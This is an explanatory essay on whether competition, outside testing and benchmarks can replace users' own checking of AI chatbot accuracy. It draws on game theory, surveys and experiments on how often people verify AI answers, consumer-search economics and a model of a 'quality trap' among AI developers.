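# Whether competition and third-party evaluation can replace user checking of AI accuracy

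## Why accuracy depends on somebody checking

AI chatbots answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code, and they state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Developers can make such errors rarer by buying better training data, testing for longer, running slower and more expensive computations, or training a model to decline when it does not know. Developer effort means whatever a developer spends to make its system answer correctly more often or say when it does not know. A developer recovers this spending only if somebody notices the improvement.

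The user is the obvious person to notice when an AI's answer is wrong. User checking means trying to find out whether an answer is correct, for instance by opening its sources, searching elsewhere or running the code. Most people check some of the time but few check every time, so developers have only a weak direct reason to spend money on accuracy. Some argue that this does no harm because everybody can rely on checks by rival developers, independent evaluators and auditors, and on public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems). Judging that argument requires some idea of how user checking affects accuracy and how much checking users do.

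### What a buyer can and cannot see

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search goods, which a shopper can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A shopper can see the cut of a dress in the shop but can't taste a tin of tuna until after buying it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using them. A motorist whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether the old part was faulty. A shop with ugly dresses loses the sale and a cannery with bad tuna loses the next one, but a garage that replaces sound parts may lose no business because its customers can't tell.

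A single chatbot supplies answers of all these kinds. When a user asks for a short program, runs it and gets an error message, the user learns of the fault within seconds, with almost no effort, before anything depends on the code. This is about as close as an AI answer comes to a search good. An answer that gives the wrong address for a restaurant is an experience good, because it looks fine on the screen and the user discovers the error only on arrival. The user loses an evening and remembers the mistake.

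A wrong legal citation can go unnoticed. A lawyer who asks for precedents receives a case name, court, year and page number in the proper format, but the case may not exist or may have decided something else. The lawyer may file the brief without reading the case, and the parties may settle before anybody looks it up. Ordinary use of the citation doesn't reveal the error, so the citation is a credence good for a lawyer who doesn't check it.

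An answer's class depends on the answer and the user as much as on the product. Code that runs but has a security hole is a credence good, like the citation. Checking can also change an answer's class. With a few minutes in a legal database, a lawyer can judge the citation before relying on it. An answer is a credence good when a user who does not check it cannot tell how good it is.

Ordinary experience is therefore a poor guide to credence goods. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a respondent who checked AI results at first and came to trust them more after long use. That inference is sensible for programs and addresses but not for citations, because a user who has stopped checking citations will notice few errors however many there are.

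### The inspection game

The inspection game is a standard model in game theory for situations where one party would cut corners if nobody checked, and another would rather not check if the work were done properly. It applies to ticket inspection and tax enforcement as well as software. Here, a developer chooses whether to make the effort needed for accuracy, and a user chooses whether to check the answer. Neither knows what the other has chosen.

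In an example with invented numbers, shirking saves the developer 2, but a developer caught shirking by the user loses 20 in refunds, reputation and departing customers. A check costs the user 1 and, if the answer is bad, prevents a loss of 50 from relying on it. In the simplest version, effort always produces a good answer, shirking always produces a bad one, and a check always finds the fault.

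| | User checks | User does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer makes the effort** | developer −2, user −1 | developer −2, user 0 |
| **Developer shirks** | developer −20, user −1 | developer 0, user −50 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the user checked every answer, the developer would always make the effort, and the user would be wasting effort on checks that never find anything. If the user stopped checking, the developer would start to shirk, and the user would have to start checking again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the user checks at random and the developer shirks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

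Suppose the user checks with probability p. By shirking, the developer saves 2 but loses 20 with probability p, so it breaks even when 20p = 2, or p = 10%. The developer does better by shirking if users check less often than that, and by making the effort if they check more often. Suppose also that the developer shirks with probability q. By skipping the check, the user saves 1 but loses 50 with probability q, and so breaks even when 50q = 1, or q = 2%. In general, the break-even checking rate is the effort the developer saves by shirking divided by its loss if caught, and the break-even shirking rate is the effort of a check divided by the loss it prevents.

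Oddly, each side's rate depends only on the other side's stakes. Doubling the developer's loss if caught, from 20 to 40, leaves shirking at 2% but cuts checking from 10% to 5%, because users can relax when the penalty is stiffer. Shirking falls only if the user's stakes change. If the burden of a check drops from 1 to 0.5, for example, the shirking rate drops to 1%. In this model, then, accuracy depends on how easily users can check and how much they stand to lose.

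The equilibrium also saves the user nothing compared with checking every answer, which costs 1 per answer. On average, the user spends 0.1 per answer on checks and loses 0.9 to unchecked bad answers (2% of answers are bad, 90% of those go unchecked, and each costs 50), for a total of 1.

Real checks often miss the fault. If a check finds a bad answer only half the time, it carries half the risk for the developer and half the benefit for the user. The rates of checking and shirking then both double, to 20% and 4%. Careful developers also make mistakes. If more than one in fifty of their answers were still wrong, a user with 50 at stake should check every answer, however much effort the developer made, but a user with less than 1 at stake should never check.

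The game's largest simplification is that it has only one user. A real developer sets one level of effort for millions of people, so the 10% makes more sense as the share of all answers that are checked than as the chance that one person checks. An individual check protects the person who makes it but barely affects the developer's choice of effort. The loss of 20 is also uncertain, because the developer suffers it only if the user who finds an error complains, leaves or tells others. Checks by outsiders would also change the developer's calculation.

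### How often people check

Evidence on how people actually check comes from experiments in which researchers observed their behavior and surveys in which people described their own habits. The two need separate treatment because people may say they check more often than they actually do.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of each answer. The instructions did not mention the chatbots' references. The researchers recorded how often participants hovered the cursor over a reference, which opens a preview on many systems, and how often they clicked through to the source. Both rates were below 25% on every system and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale, even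 for systems with poor references. The sample was small and cursor movement is a rough proxy for attention, but the rates were low even though participants had been asked to judge accuracy.

A larger experiment found far more checking, but it was spread very unevenly. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below it. Half the answers each person saw were wrong. A browser extension, which participants had agreed to install, logged the pages they opened. Websites other than AI tools were visited by 82 people for all six questions, by only 54 for some of them, and by 63 for none. Checking in this experiment looks like a trait of the person. People who trusted chatbots more visited such sites less, and people visited them more when they thought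 a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the answer was correct made no detectable difference.

The last finding is to be expected of a credence good, because users who could see which answers were bad would check those. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found the same in one part of their experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave eight hard medical questions to 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. Each AI answer included source links and had a Google search panel beside it. The group that saw no information about the model's confidence clicked a link on about 56% of questions and ran a web search on about 34%, and neither rate differed reliably between right and wrong answers. Another group, which saw a confidence estimate for each step of the model's reasoning, clicked a link on about 32% of questions and ran a search on about 25%. Changing the display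 alone therefore lowered link-clicking by more than 20 percentage points.

These rates are far higher than the undergraduates', and the settings partly explain why. Medical questions feel serious, the search tools were in plain view, and Yazan and colleagues paid a small bonus for accuracy to people who knew software was logging their browsing. People probably check less often in everyday life than in either of the larger experiments, though someone with a real illness or lawsuit has more reason to check than any paid volunteer.

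Checking also failed often. Villavicencio and colleagues found that participants who were given no confidence information ended up with the right answer 82% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Each question had two choices, so when the AI was wrong, people did little better than chance despite clicking and searching. Yazan and colleagues found that visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy, while consulting another AI tool did. This was a hard test, because they used questions on which search results themselves mislead. Still, the version of the inspection game in which a check misses half the faults seems more realistic than the version in which it misses none.

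Survey estimates of how many people check AI output range from a small minority to nearly everyone, and much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it at least once; 24% had done so rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The survey also asked about five habits of careful use, including verifying the accuracy of output before using it. For each habit, between 46% and 56% of employees said they followed it most of the time or always.

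So the same workforce can appear careless or fairly careful, depending on which survey question a reader picks. The careless version is repeated more often. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite the survey as finding that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy, which presents an occasional lapse as a habit. They also cite an index by the consultancy EY, which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content (27% in Germany).

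The disagreement also comes partly from using different denominators. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, reports that across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. Both figures are correct, but the 42% is the relevant one for how chatbot users behave.

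Clicking is also a loose measure of checking. The Reuters Institute found that 51% of chatbot users who click through do so because they want more detail. The technology site The Decoder reports that 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. Other surveys find less clicking. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study for a publishers' association, whose members lose traffic when readers do not click.

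The way a survey asks about checking affects how much checking it finds, and the clearest case is a pair of American surveys from May 2025. Kelley and colleagues, at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, asked an open question about whether people check AI results, and why and how. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, 13% said "always", and 24% said rarely or not at all. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 people who use chatbots at least monthly how often they used each of seven ways of verifying an answer. In that survey, 94.7% verified some of the time, 39 people never did, and 14 always did. The list included discussing the topic with a friend, which nearly everyone does sometimes. The survey also asked about each method separately, which makes "always" harder to claim than in an open answer about one's habits.

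All of these surveys rely on self-reports. The Reuters Institute warns that its figures may be too high or too low because people misremember or want to give a respectable answer. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that employees under-report complacent use even in an anonymous survey. Since checking is the respectable answer, people are more likely to overstate how much they check than to understate it. The experiments cannot show by how much, because none followed the same people through ordinary use.

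The reasons people give for checking or not checking are more consistent than the rates, and they match the quantities in the inspection game fairly well. Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues skip the check because it takes time. One uses AI "to be quick and that's an extra step". Others have little to lose because they use AI for entertainment or small tasks. Others think a bad answer is unlikely, for instance because the AI "has access to the entire internet". In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of people said that important or high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check, and 52% said they wanted to be accurate before passing information on. One participant in the study by Ryser and colleagues trusted an answer completely if it was "ok to be wrong" and 70–80% if it had to be right.

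People therefore respond to stakes and effort roughly as the game predicts. It is harder for them to respond to the actual risk of error, which they have to guess. About 11% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. People who check this way will catch absurd answers but miss plausible errors, such as invented legal citations, which are made to look real. As models improve, the remaining errors may well be harder to spot, and a long run of good answers gives users less reason to check.

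Most of these rates look ample next to the 10% in the worked example, but the example's numbers are invented, and a check alone gives a developer little to fear. The deterrent to shirking is the chance that a user will check a bad answer, recognise the fault and then do something that costs the developer money. Some errors will fail to meet each of these conditions. A professional tester could ask a system thousands of questions, have experts mark the answers and publish the results for every buyer to read, for less than it would cost millions of users to check for themselves. Could such testing deter shirking in place of users' own checks?

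## The argument that a few checkers can protect everyone

Economists have argued since the 1970s that careless buyers can do well in a market with enough careful buyers, known as the informed minority. A shop that sells everyone the same goods at the same price can't exploit careless buyers without driving away careful ones. The case for leaving AI accuracy to outside testers uses the same reasoning, but professionals do most of the checking instead of careful buyers.

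### How careful shoppers protect the rest

The argument was originally about prices. Salop and Stiglitz (1977), in *Bargains and Ripoffs*, modelled a market in which some consumers know every shop's price and others know none. As Varian (1980) explains in *A Model of Sales*, the informed consumers always go to a cheap shop and the uninformed choose a shop at random. If enough consumers are informed, every shop has to charge the competitive price, the lowest that covers its costs, and the uninformed pay that price too.

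Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, applied the argument to law. They thought courts and legislatures should stop asking whether the typical consumer was well informed and ask instead whether enough consumers shopped around to keep the market competitive.

Schwartz and Wilde's example was electric clothes dryers. Suppose a dryer costs a shop $200, the competitive price is $400 (the extra $200 covers rent, other fixed costs and a normal return), and customers would pay up to $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 earns $300 on each dryer instead of $200, but sells only to people who visit no other shop. If a third of customers compare shops, it sells two-thirds as many dryers, and two-thirds of $300 is $200, so it gains nothing. On these figures, a market could be competitive even if two-thirds of buyers knew only the price they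 paid. Schwartz and Wilde cited surveys in which 35% or more of people buying large appliances had visited at least two shops.

The one-third figure depends entirely on the costs and prices in the example. In the earlier American debate over disclosing interest rates, Senator Douglas thought that 10% of borrowers could police the market, while a national commission thought that between a third and a half had to know the rates. Schwartz and Wilde pointed out that neither had justified its figure.

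They also assumed that shoppers could judge what they were comparing. This is reasonable for prices but less so for quality that shows only in use, and they noted that no model of this type dealt with credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. The theory therefore does not cover an unchecked legal citation from a chatbot unless someone first makes its quality visible to buyers, such as by publishing an error rate.

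### How many checkers a developer would have to fear

The dryer calculation also applies to accuracy. Suppose a developer has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It spends $8 a month per subscriber on computing and another $3 million a month on expert reviewers and testing to keep answers accurate, which leaves a monthly profit of $9 million. If it cut the reviewers and testing and nobody noticed, its profit would rise to $12 million. If the subscribers who check answers noticed and left, the developer would lose their share of that $12 million. Losing a quarter of subscribers would bring profit back to $9 million, so the developer gains from the cut only if fewer than a quarter would leave. In general, the threshold is the cost of the accuracy work divided by the profit before paying for it.

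The number of subscribers therefore matters. With ten million, profit before effort is $120 million, and the same $3 million of effort is worth making if skipping it would lose the developer as little as 2.5% of its revenue. This lower threshold applies only to effort whose cost doesn't grow with the number of users, such as buying better training data. The cost of effort on each answer, such as a longer computation, grows with use, so the threshold stays at 25%. So a small minority of checkers can protect a large developer's training budget much more easily than its spending on each answer.

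The threshold is 25% of revenue, so a company with 10,000 subscriptions counts as much as 10,000 individual subscribers. Only customers who leave count toward it, so checkers have to account for more than 25% of revenue if some of them miss the decline in quality or stay anyway.

The sharp threshold comes from treating effort as all or nothing. Protection grows gradually in a model from Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015). Two sellers offer a main product at a price everyone sees, plus an add-on, such as a hotel minibar, whose price only "savvy" buyers consider in advance. Armstrong notes that much the same analysis applies to quality that only some buyers can judge, with a low add-on price corresponding to high quality. In one version, where the add-on costs nothing to supply, its price is (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the savvy share of buyers. The price is 0.50, the monopoly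 price, if nobody is savvy, and zero if everybody is. It falls only to 0.47 if 10% are savvy and to 0.33 if half are. So if a developer can reduce accuracy a little at a time, a few checkers may protect everyone only slightly.

### Five premises for AI

For outside checks to do the work of user checking, five things have to be true:

1. Somebody competent checks the system's answers.
2. Ordinary users get the same system that the checkers examined.
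3. The findings reach buyers.
4. Enough buyers act on the findings.
5. The developer loses more from those buyers' decisions than it saves by making less effort.

Competent checking is easier to get from professionals than from users, who often miss errors when they check. A testing organisation can hire doctors to mark medical answers. Experts have also been paid to judge other goods that buyers find difficult to assess. Schwartz and Wilde pointed to the magazines that rate cars and stereos.

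Testing an AI model can also inform far more people than inspecting a garage, because millions of people use the same model, provided the developer delivers the version it submitted for testing. But those users may want different things from the model, and Schwartz and Wilde expected careful shoppers to protect others only when the two groups wanted similar things. Programmers notice bad code because it fails when they run it, so their departures would punish a developer for bad code but not for bad medical advice.

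Publishing a finished test result costs very little, and a buyer can read a ranking without understanding how the tester produced it. Acting on the ranking can also be easy, since a person can switch chatbots in minutes and many businesses employ purchasing specialists to compare suppliers. Switching is slower for a company that has built a model into its own software, but its decision involves far more money. Scale is the best support for the claim that inaccuracy would lose a developer more money than it saved, because a large developer can spread the cost of better training over an enormous number of users.

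### Substitutes and complements

If all five premises held for every kind of error, outside checking could fully replace user checking. Developers would make as much effort as before even if every user stopped checking. Buyers would still have to look at test results and sometimes switch products, but that is far less work than opening the sources behind each answer.

If outside checks only partly replace user checking, developers put in less effort when users stop checking, but the drop is smaller than it would be without outside checks. This could happen if testers covered some errors and not others. A tester can measure how often a chatbot gets well-known medical facts right, but does not see whether it has correctly summarised a particular tenant's lease. Testing could therefore keep up developers' effort on medical facts while their effort on leases declined.

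Outside checks and user checks are complements if each has more effect when there is more of the other. Suppose a developer would lose money by cutting its effort on accuracy only if the cut drove away at least 25% of its revenue. If published test results would drive away 15% and users' own discoveries another 15%, the two together would deter the cut, but neither would alone. A user who stops checking because testers are at work would then also weaken the testers' influence.

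### Who reads software licences

The case for substitution depends on enough people comparing products when it is easy to do so. A study tested that assumption outside AI by looking at software licences, the contracts that set out what buyers may do with a program and what the seller owes them if it fails. American courts have relied on the informed minority argument when deciding whether to enforce such terms.

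Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how many shoppers open a licence before buying. They used browsing records for January 2007 from 45,091 American households that had agreed to install tracking software. The sample included 66 companies, of which 56 sold software and ten gave it away. All the companies posted their licences online but did not make buyers open them.

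The records did not show who intended to buy, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper, from anyone who opened two pages on a company's site to only those who began to check out. They counted a licence as opened if the page stayed up for at least one second. The figures below cover the companies that sold software and combine each household's visits to the same company during the month.

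| Definition of a shopper | Visits | Visits with licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
| Opened at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Began to check out | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

Even these figures overstate reading, because half of those in the first two groups who opened a licence spent no more than about 30 seconds on it. The average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. A later published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, and again found that one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence.

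The researchers then estimated how many informed buyers would be enough to stop a seller from cutting quality, using much the same calculation as in the chatbot example. They put the cost of a year's maintenance and support at about 20% of a program's price. Even if a seller that dropped this support lost every informed buyer, it would still make more money unless about 20% of buyers were informed, roughly 200 times the share the researchers observed.

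Shoppers might have relied on somebody else to read the licence, which would be closer to third-party evaluation. To check, the researchers listed 25 popular sites that might discuss licence terms, including consumer magazines and technology news. In 148,552 visits to the software companies, they found only three shoppers who had opened a page with information about licences, and two of those had downloaded a program for analysing licences. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* recounts that even when the company PC Pitstop put a clause in a licence offering possible "financial compensation" to users who read it, four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize.

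The results did not surprise Technology Liberation Front (2009), which responded to an early version in a blog post with "Well, of course not. Do you?" The writer skims software licences but reads moving companies' contracts more carefully, which suggests that more people would read contracts when more is at stake.

A more serious reply is that licences are not as bad as they could be. Bakos and colleagues cite earlier work by Marotta-Wurgler, who found that almost all of 647 licences favored the seller more than the law's default rules did, but that not all of them gave buyers only the legal minimum. If hardly any buyers read licences, something else must be restraining sellers, perhaps fear of lawsuits or of a bad reputation. In February 2009, for instance, a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, major news outlets picked up the story, and Facebook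 changed the terms again. One reader was enough because the press told everyone else. But the researchers point out that the press would take little interest in the terms of hundreds of obscure software companies.

Others hoped that making licences easier to find would create an informed minority. According to *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, this hope lay behind a set of legal principles that asked software sellers to post their licences online. The 2014 version of the study gives little reason for that hope, because the obstacle seemed to be reading and understanding a licence rather than finding it. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that, at least in this context, disclosure was "great in theory but a complete failure in practice".

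The argument is stronger for AI accuracy than for licence terms in one important respect. A licence clause matters only in an occasional dispute, while a wrong answer can matter on any day, and people check AI answers far more often than one time in 1,000. The study therefore doesn't rule out an informed minority for AI. But it does show that people may not compare products even when comparing is easy, and that they may not read information on other websites, so test results may not reach buyers. A short accuracy ranking is at least much easier to read than a licence.

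### Why checkers free-ride on each other

An informed minority is also hard to maintain, because each member would rather leave the work to the others. Armstrong shows this with a version of Varian's model. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to every buyer. A buyer can spend 0.05 to learn both prices or pick a seller at random. If nobody learns the prices, both sellers charge 1, and if everybody does, both charge zero. In either case the two prices are the same, so a buyer gains nothing by learning them. Learning the prices is worth the 0.05 only when some buyers are informed and others are not.

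With these numbers, the market can settle with about 95% of buyers informed and average spending of about 0.1 per buyer, including any spending on information. This is good for the uninformed, but there is still too little checking, because buyers ignore the benefit to everyone else when deciding whether to learn the prices. The market can also get stuck with nobody informed and everybody paying 1.

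Protecting careless buyers can make this worse. In the same example, a few unlucky buyers pay close to 1, so suppose a regulator caps the price at 0.25. If the same share of buyers kept comparing, every price would fall to a quarter of its old level, and so would the gain from comparing. That gain would be less than the 0.05 it costs to compare, so everybody stops, and both sellers charge 0.25. Buyers then pay two and a half times as much as before. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, but the example shows how a safeguard can fail by removing other people's reason to check.

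Free-riding on AI checks has a limit, because a user who checks a medical answer may avoid a mistake that no other user's check would have caught. But complaining about the error or publishing it, which puts pressure on the developer, mostly benefits other people. Published test results are even easier to free-ride on, since anyone can read them without helping to pay for the test, and this can leave benchmarks underfunded. The legal scholars Robert Hillman and Jeff Rachlinski, whom Bakos and colleagues discuss, expected online shopping to produce more informed buyers, but still too few because of free-riding.

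### When a seller can tell who checks

Careful buyers protect careless ones only if the seller has to offer both the same terms. Schwartz and Wilde thought this was usual in mass sales, where a shop assistant who serves hundreds of people can't easily find out who has compared prices. A car dealer who spends an hour bargaining with one customer can find out, and can then offer good terms to careful buyers and bad ones to everybody else, which leaves careless buyers unprotected. In the version of Armstrong's model where sellers can charge the two groups different prices, informed buyers pay only what the product costs to supply, uninformed buyers pay the monopoly price, and adding more informed buyers changes neither price.

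A chatbot is a mass product, but its developer can know more about each customer than a car dealer does. The developer can record which questions a person asks, whether they open the sources and how often they complain. With those records, it could devote less computation to people who never check. A developer that recognised an outside tester could also give that tester better answers than the public gets.

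The developer may not need to identify the customers who check, because customers can sort themselves. Armstrong gives the example of a seller who offers a car at a low price with expensive servicing later, or at a higher price with servicing included. Buyers who think ahead choose the second offer, and the rest choose the first. An AI developer could likewise sell a cheap, quick service and an expensive, carefully tested one. People who cared about accuracy would pay for the better service, and their demands would no longer protect users of the cheap one.

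Careless buyers can also harm careful ones. *Competition in search markets with naive consumers* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2022) models firms that can design inferior products to sell to people who misjudge quality. Careful buyers then have to search longer to find a good product. In the model, the share of good products falls towards zero as searching becomes easier, so standardised product information, which makes searching easier, can leave the market worse off. Benchmark scores are this type of information, so making AI systems easier to compare will not necessarily make them more accurate.

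## What competition does when buyers cannot see accuracy

Competition might keep AI systems accurate even if few users check answers, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival and developers whose systems make fewer errors have a reason to advertise that. Economists and computer scientists have modelled such markets, with conflicting results. In some models competition gives users nearly the best service possible, but in others every developer stays unreliable even though better technology exists.

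### Reputation needs a price premium

A firm that cheats its customers may lose later sales worth more than it saved. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) concluded that this threat keeps quality up without help from the courts only if customers pay more than good quality costs to produce. A firm that only covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it does best to take the short-term gain from promising high quality and delivering low quality. Buyers who foresee this won't pay for high quality at all. The excess over cost, or price premium, gives the firm an income that it would lose by cheating. The idea is old. Adam Smith thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

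Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's AI subscription costs $200 to supply carefully and $170 to supply carelessly, and that the interest rate is 10%. If a careless developer loses all its customers after one year, it saves $30 per subscription once but gives up its premium, the amount it charges above $200, in every later year. A premium of $3 is enough to deter it, because $3 a year forever is worth $30 today. In general, the premium must be at least the saving from supplying carelessly multiplied by the interest rate.

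The premium is this small only because Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers share information freely, so everyone knows about the cheating by the next purchase. They noted that the premium would have to be higher if buyers communicated poorly or forgot, or if uninformed new customers kept arriving.

| Who finds out, and when | Premium needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone, after 1 year | $3 |
| Everyone, after 5 years | $18 |
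| Everyone, after 10 years | $48 |
| A quarter of buyers after 1 year, the rest never | $102 |
| Nobody | No premium is enough |

A developer that cheats also collects the premium, so a higher price doesn't improve quality unless some buyers eventually notice the cheating. Klein and Leffler had experience goods in mind, such as clothes that lose their colour in the wash. The last row of the table may apply to credence goods, such as a legal citation that the lawyer never looks up.

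In the model, the premium survives competition because buyers know what careful production costs and distrust any seller whose price is so low that it would lose nothing by cheating. Instead of cutting prices, rivals compete by spending on things they could not resell, such as advertising, and a firm that cheats loses the value of that spending along with its customers. Carl Shapiro's 1983 work likewise treated the premium as a return on reputation. But few chatbot users know what a careful answer costs to produce, and the rest may see a low price as just a bargain.

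### Why silence should give bad developers away

A developer could also publish its error rate before anybody buys. In theory, if one developer does so, nearly all the others have to follow.

Suppose five developers have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each knows its own rate, but buyers know only the average, 6%, and treat all five alike. The developer with a 2% rate gains by publishing an audited figure. The average among the other four is 7%, so the developers at 4% and 6% also gain by publishing. The remaining two average 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes too. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers can then infer that it has the highest error rate. Economists call this unravelling. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, credit the argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

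The argument holds only if published figures are true and inexpensive to produce, and if buyers notice when a developer has published nothing and assume the worst. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in 2003 that voluntary disclosure can fail when some customers don't understand what firms disclose, and that compulsory disclosure can then make people better off. If only one buyer in five understood error rates, the developer with an 8% error rate could win over only that fifth by publishing, which might not cover the cost of the audit. The other four-fifths would still treat a developer that publishes nothing as average. Oliver Board found in 2009 that competition can weaken a firm's reason to disclose.

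Almost nobody opened the software licences that sellers had posted online, so most users probably won't draw any conclusions when a developer doesn't publish a test report.

### Two developers and a costly reliable model

Zhang and colleagues built a model of AI competition around this kind of limited understanding. Two developers compete for users who differ in which one they find more convenient, for instance because of the software they already use. The strength of these attachments is t. The game has three steps:

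1. Each developer chooses an ordinary model or a reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, which costs each user ℓ. It costs the developer an extra c per user and a fixed amount F.
2. A developer with a reliable model can buy an amount x of certification, such as an audit or a standardised test report, for kx²/2. Certification is always truthful, but only some users understand it. Their share is λ = λ₀ + ρx, where λ₀ is the share who would understand without any extra effort by the developer and ρ measures how well certification gets through.
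3. The developers set prices, and users choose.

Users who understand the certification count the full benefit v when they choose a model. The rest count none of it, although they would enjoy it if they bought the reliable model. All users notice that the reliable model is slower. On average, they therefore see its advantage as λv − ℓ, when it is actually v − ℓ.

When only one developer is reliable, it wins more than half the market only if the advantage users see exceeds the extra running cost c. The rest of the analysis depends on three thresholds for the fixed cost F.

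- F_H is the most that a developer would pay to become the only reliable one. It equals kB²/(2D) − t/2, where B = 3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v and D = 9tk − (ρv)². The t/2 is what each developer earns when neither is reliable.
- F_L is the most that a developer would pay to stay reliable when its rival is reliable too. It equals t/2 minus the profit from switching to the ordinary model.
- F_W is the most that society should pay to have one reliable developer instead of none.

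If F is above F_H, neither developer wants to be the first to become reliable. If F is below F_L, both can remain reliable. If F is between these thresholds, the market has one reliable and one unreliable developer when F_H is larger, and could settle with both reliable or both unreliable when F_L is larger. Zhang and colleagues use the term "quality trap" for the case where F is above both F_H and F_L but below F_W, so both developers stay unreliable although society would gain from having a reliable one.

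An example with t = 1, c = 0.3, ℓ = 0.2, v = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 and k = 1 shows how large the trap can be. Two ordinary developers each charge 1, serve half the market and earn 0.5.

Suppose 20% of users initially understand certification. A developer that became reliable would do best to buy enough certification to raise that share to about 32%. Users would then perceive its model's advantage as about 0.29 on average, when the true advantage is 1.3. Since 0.29 is slightly less than the extra running cost of 0.3, the developer would win just under half the market. It would earn about 0.46 before paying the fixed cost F, less than the 0.5 it earns by staying unreliable. It would therefore stay unreliable even if F were zero, although society would gain from the change at any F up to about 0.47.

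If 80% of users understand certification to begin with, the developer raises the share to about 96%, charges about 1.62, wins about two-thirds of the market and earns 0.81 before the fixed cost. The thresholds for these and two other cases are:

| Users who understand at the start | F_H (become the only reliable one) | F_L (stay reliable alongside a rival) | F_W (worth it for society) |
|---|---|---|---|
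| 20% | −0.035 | −0.004 | 0.474 |
| 50% | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.546 |
| 80% | 0.311 | 0.266 | 0.608 |
| 100% | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.639 |

With 80% comprehension, both developers are reliable if the fixed cost is below 0.27, only one is if it is between 0.27 and 0.31, and neither is if it is above 0.31. The trap remains even in the last row, where everyone understands and nobody needs certification, because a developer can't charge each user the full value of better answers and so still turns down some investments that society would want. Limited understanding makes the gap much wider.

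When both developers are reliable, their prices rise by the extra running cost, but neither recovers the fixed cost. Each earns 0.5 − F, so both would be better off if neither had invested. They stay reliable only because the first to stop would lose too many customers.

Scale also has a limited advantage in the example. A large developer's fixed cost F is small per user, but no positive F is worth paying when comprehension starts at 20%. Comprehension would have to start at about 27% before even a small F was worth paying. Cheaper certification could also make a small F worth paying. Halving its cost, to k = 0.5, would not quite be enough, but cutting it to k = 0.4 would. An outside body that paid for testing might therefore change a developer's decision even if users understood no more at the start.

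Fiercer competition has less effect than higher comprehension, because easier switching helps only if enough users can tell which product is more accurate. If users' attachments were half as strong (t = 0.5), so that they switched more readily, F_H would stay at about −0.035 at 20% comprehension and rise from 0.126 to 0.139 at 50%.

The model is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that users who don't understand certification act as if reliability were worth nothing to them, and never learn from experience, friends or a developer's reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that reputations form slowly when people can't tell whether an answer was right. That is reasonable for legal citations but less so for code that fails when it runs. The parameter values in the example are also invented, so its figures illustrate how the trap works but don't measure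 its size in the real market.

### Liability and minimum standards

Legal liability might encourage reliability even when users can't reward it, because it works without users having to understand anything. Zhang and colleagues add liability by making the developer of an ordinary model pay for some of the harm caused by its extra errors. This has the same effect on competition as lowering the extra cost of the reliable model. F_H and F_L both rise, so developers stay unreliable over a smaller range of fixed costs.

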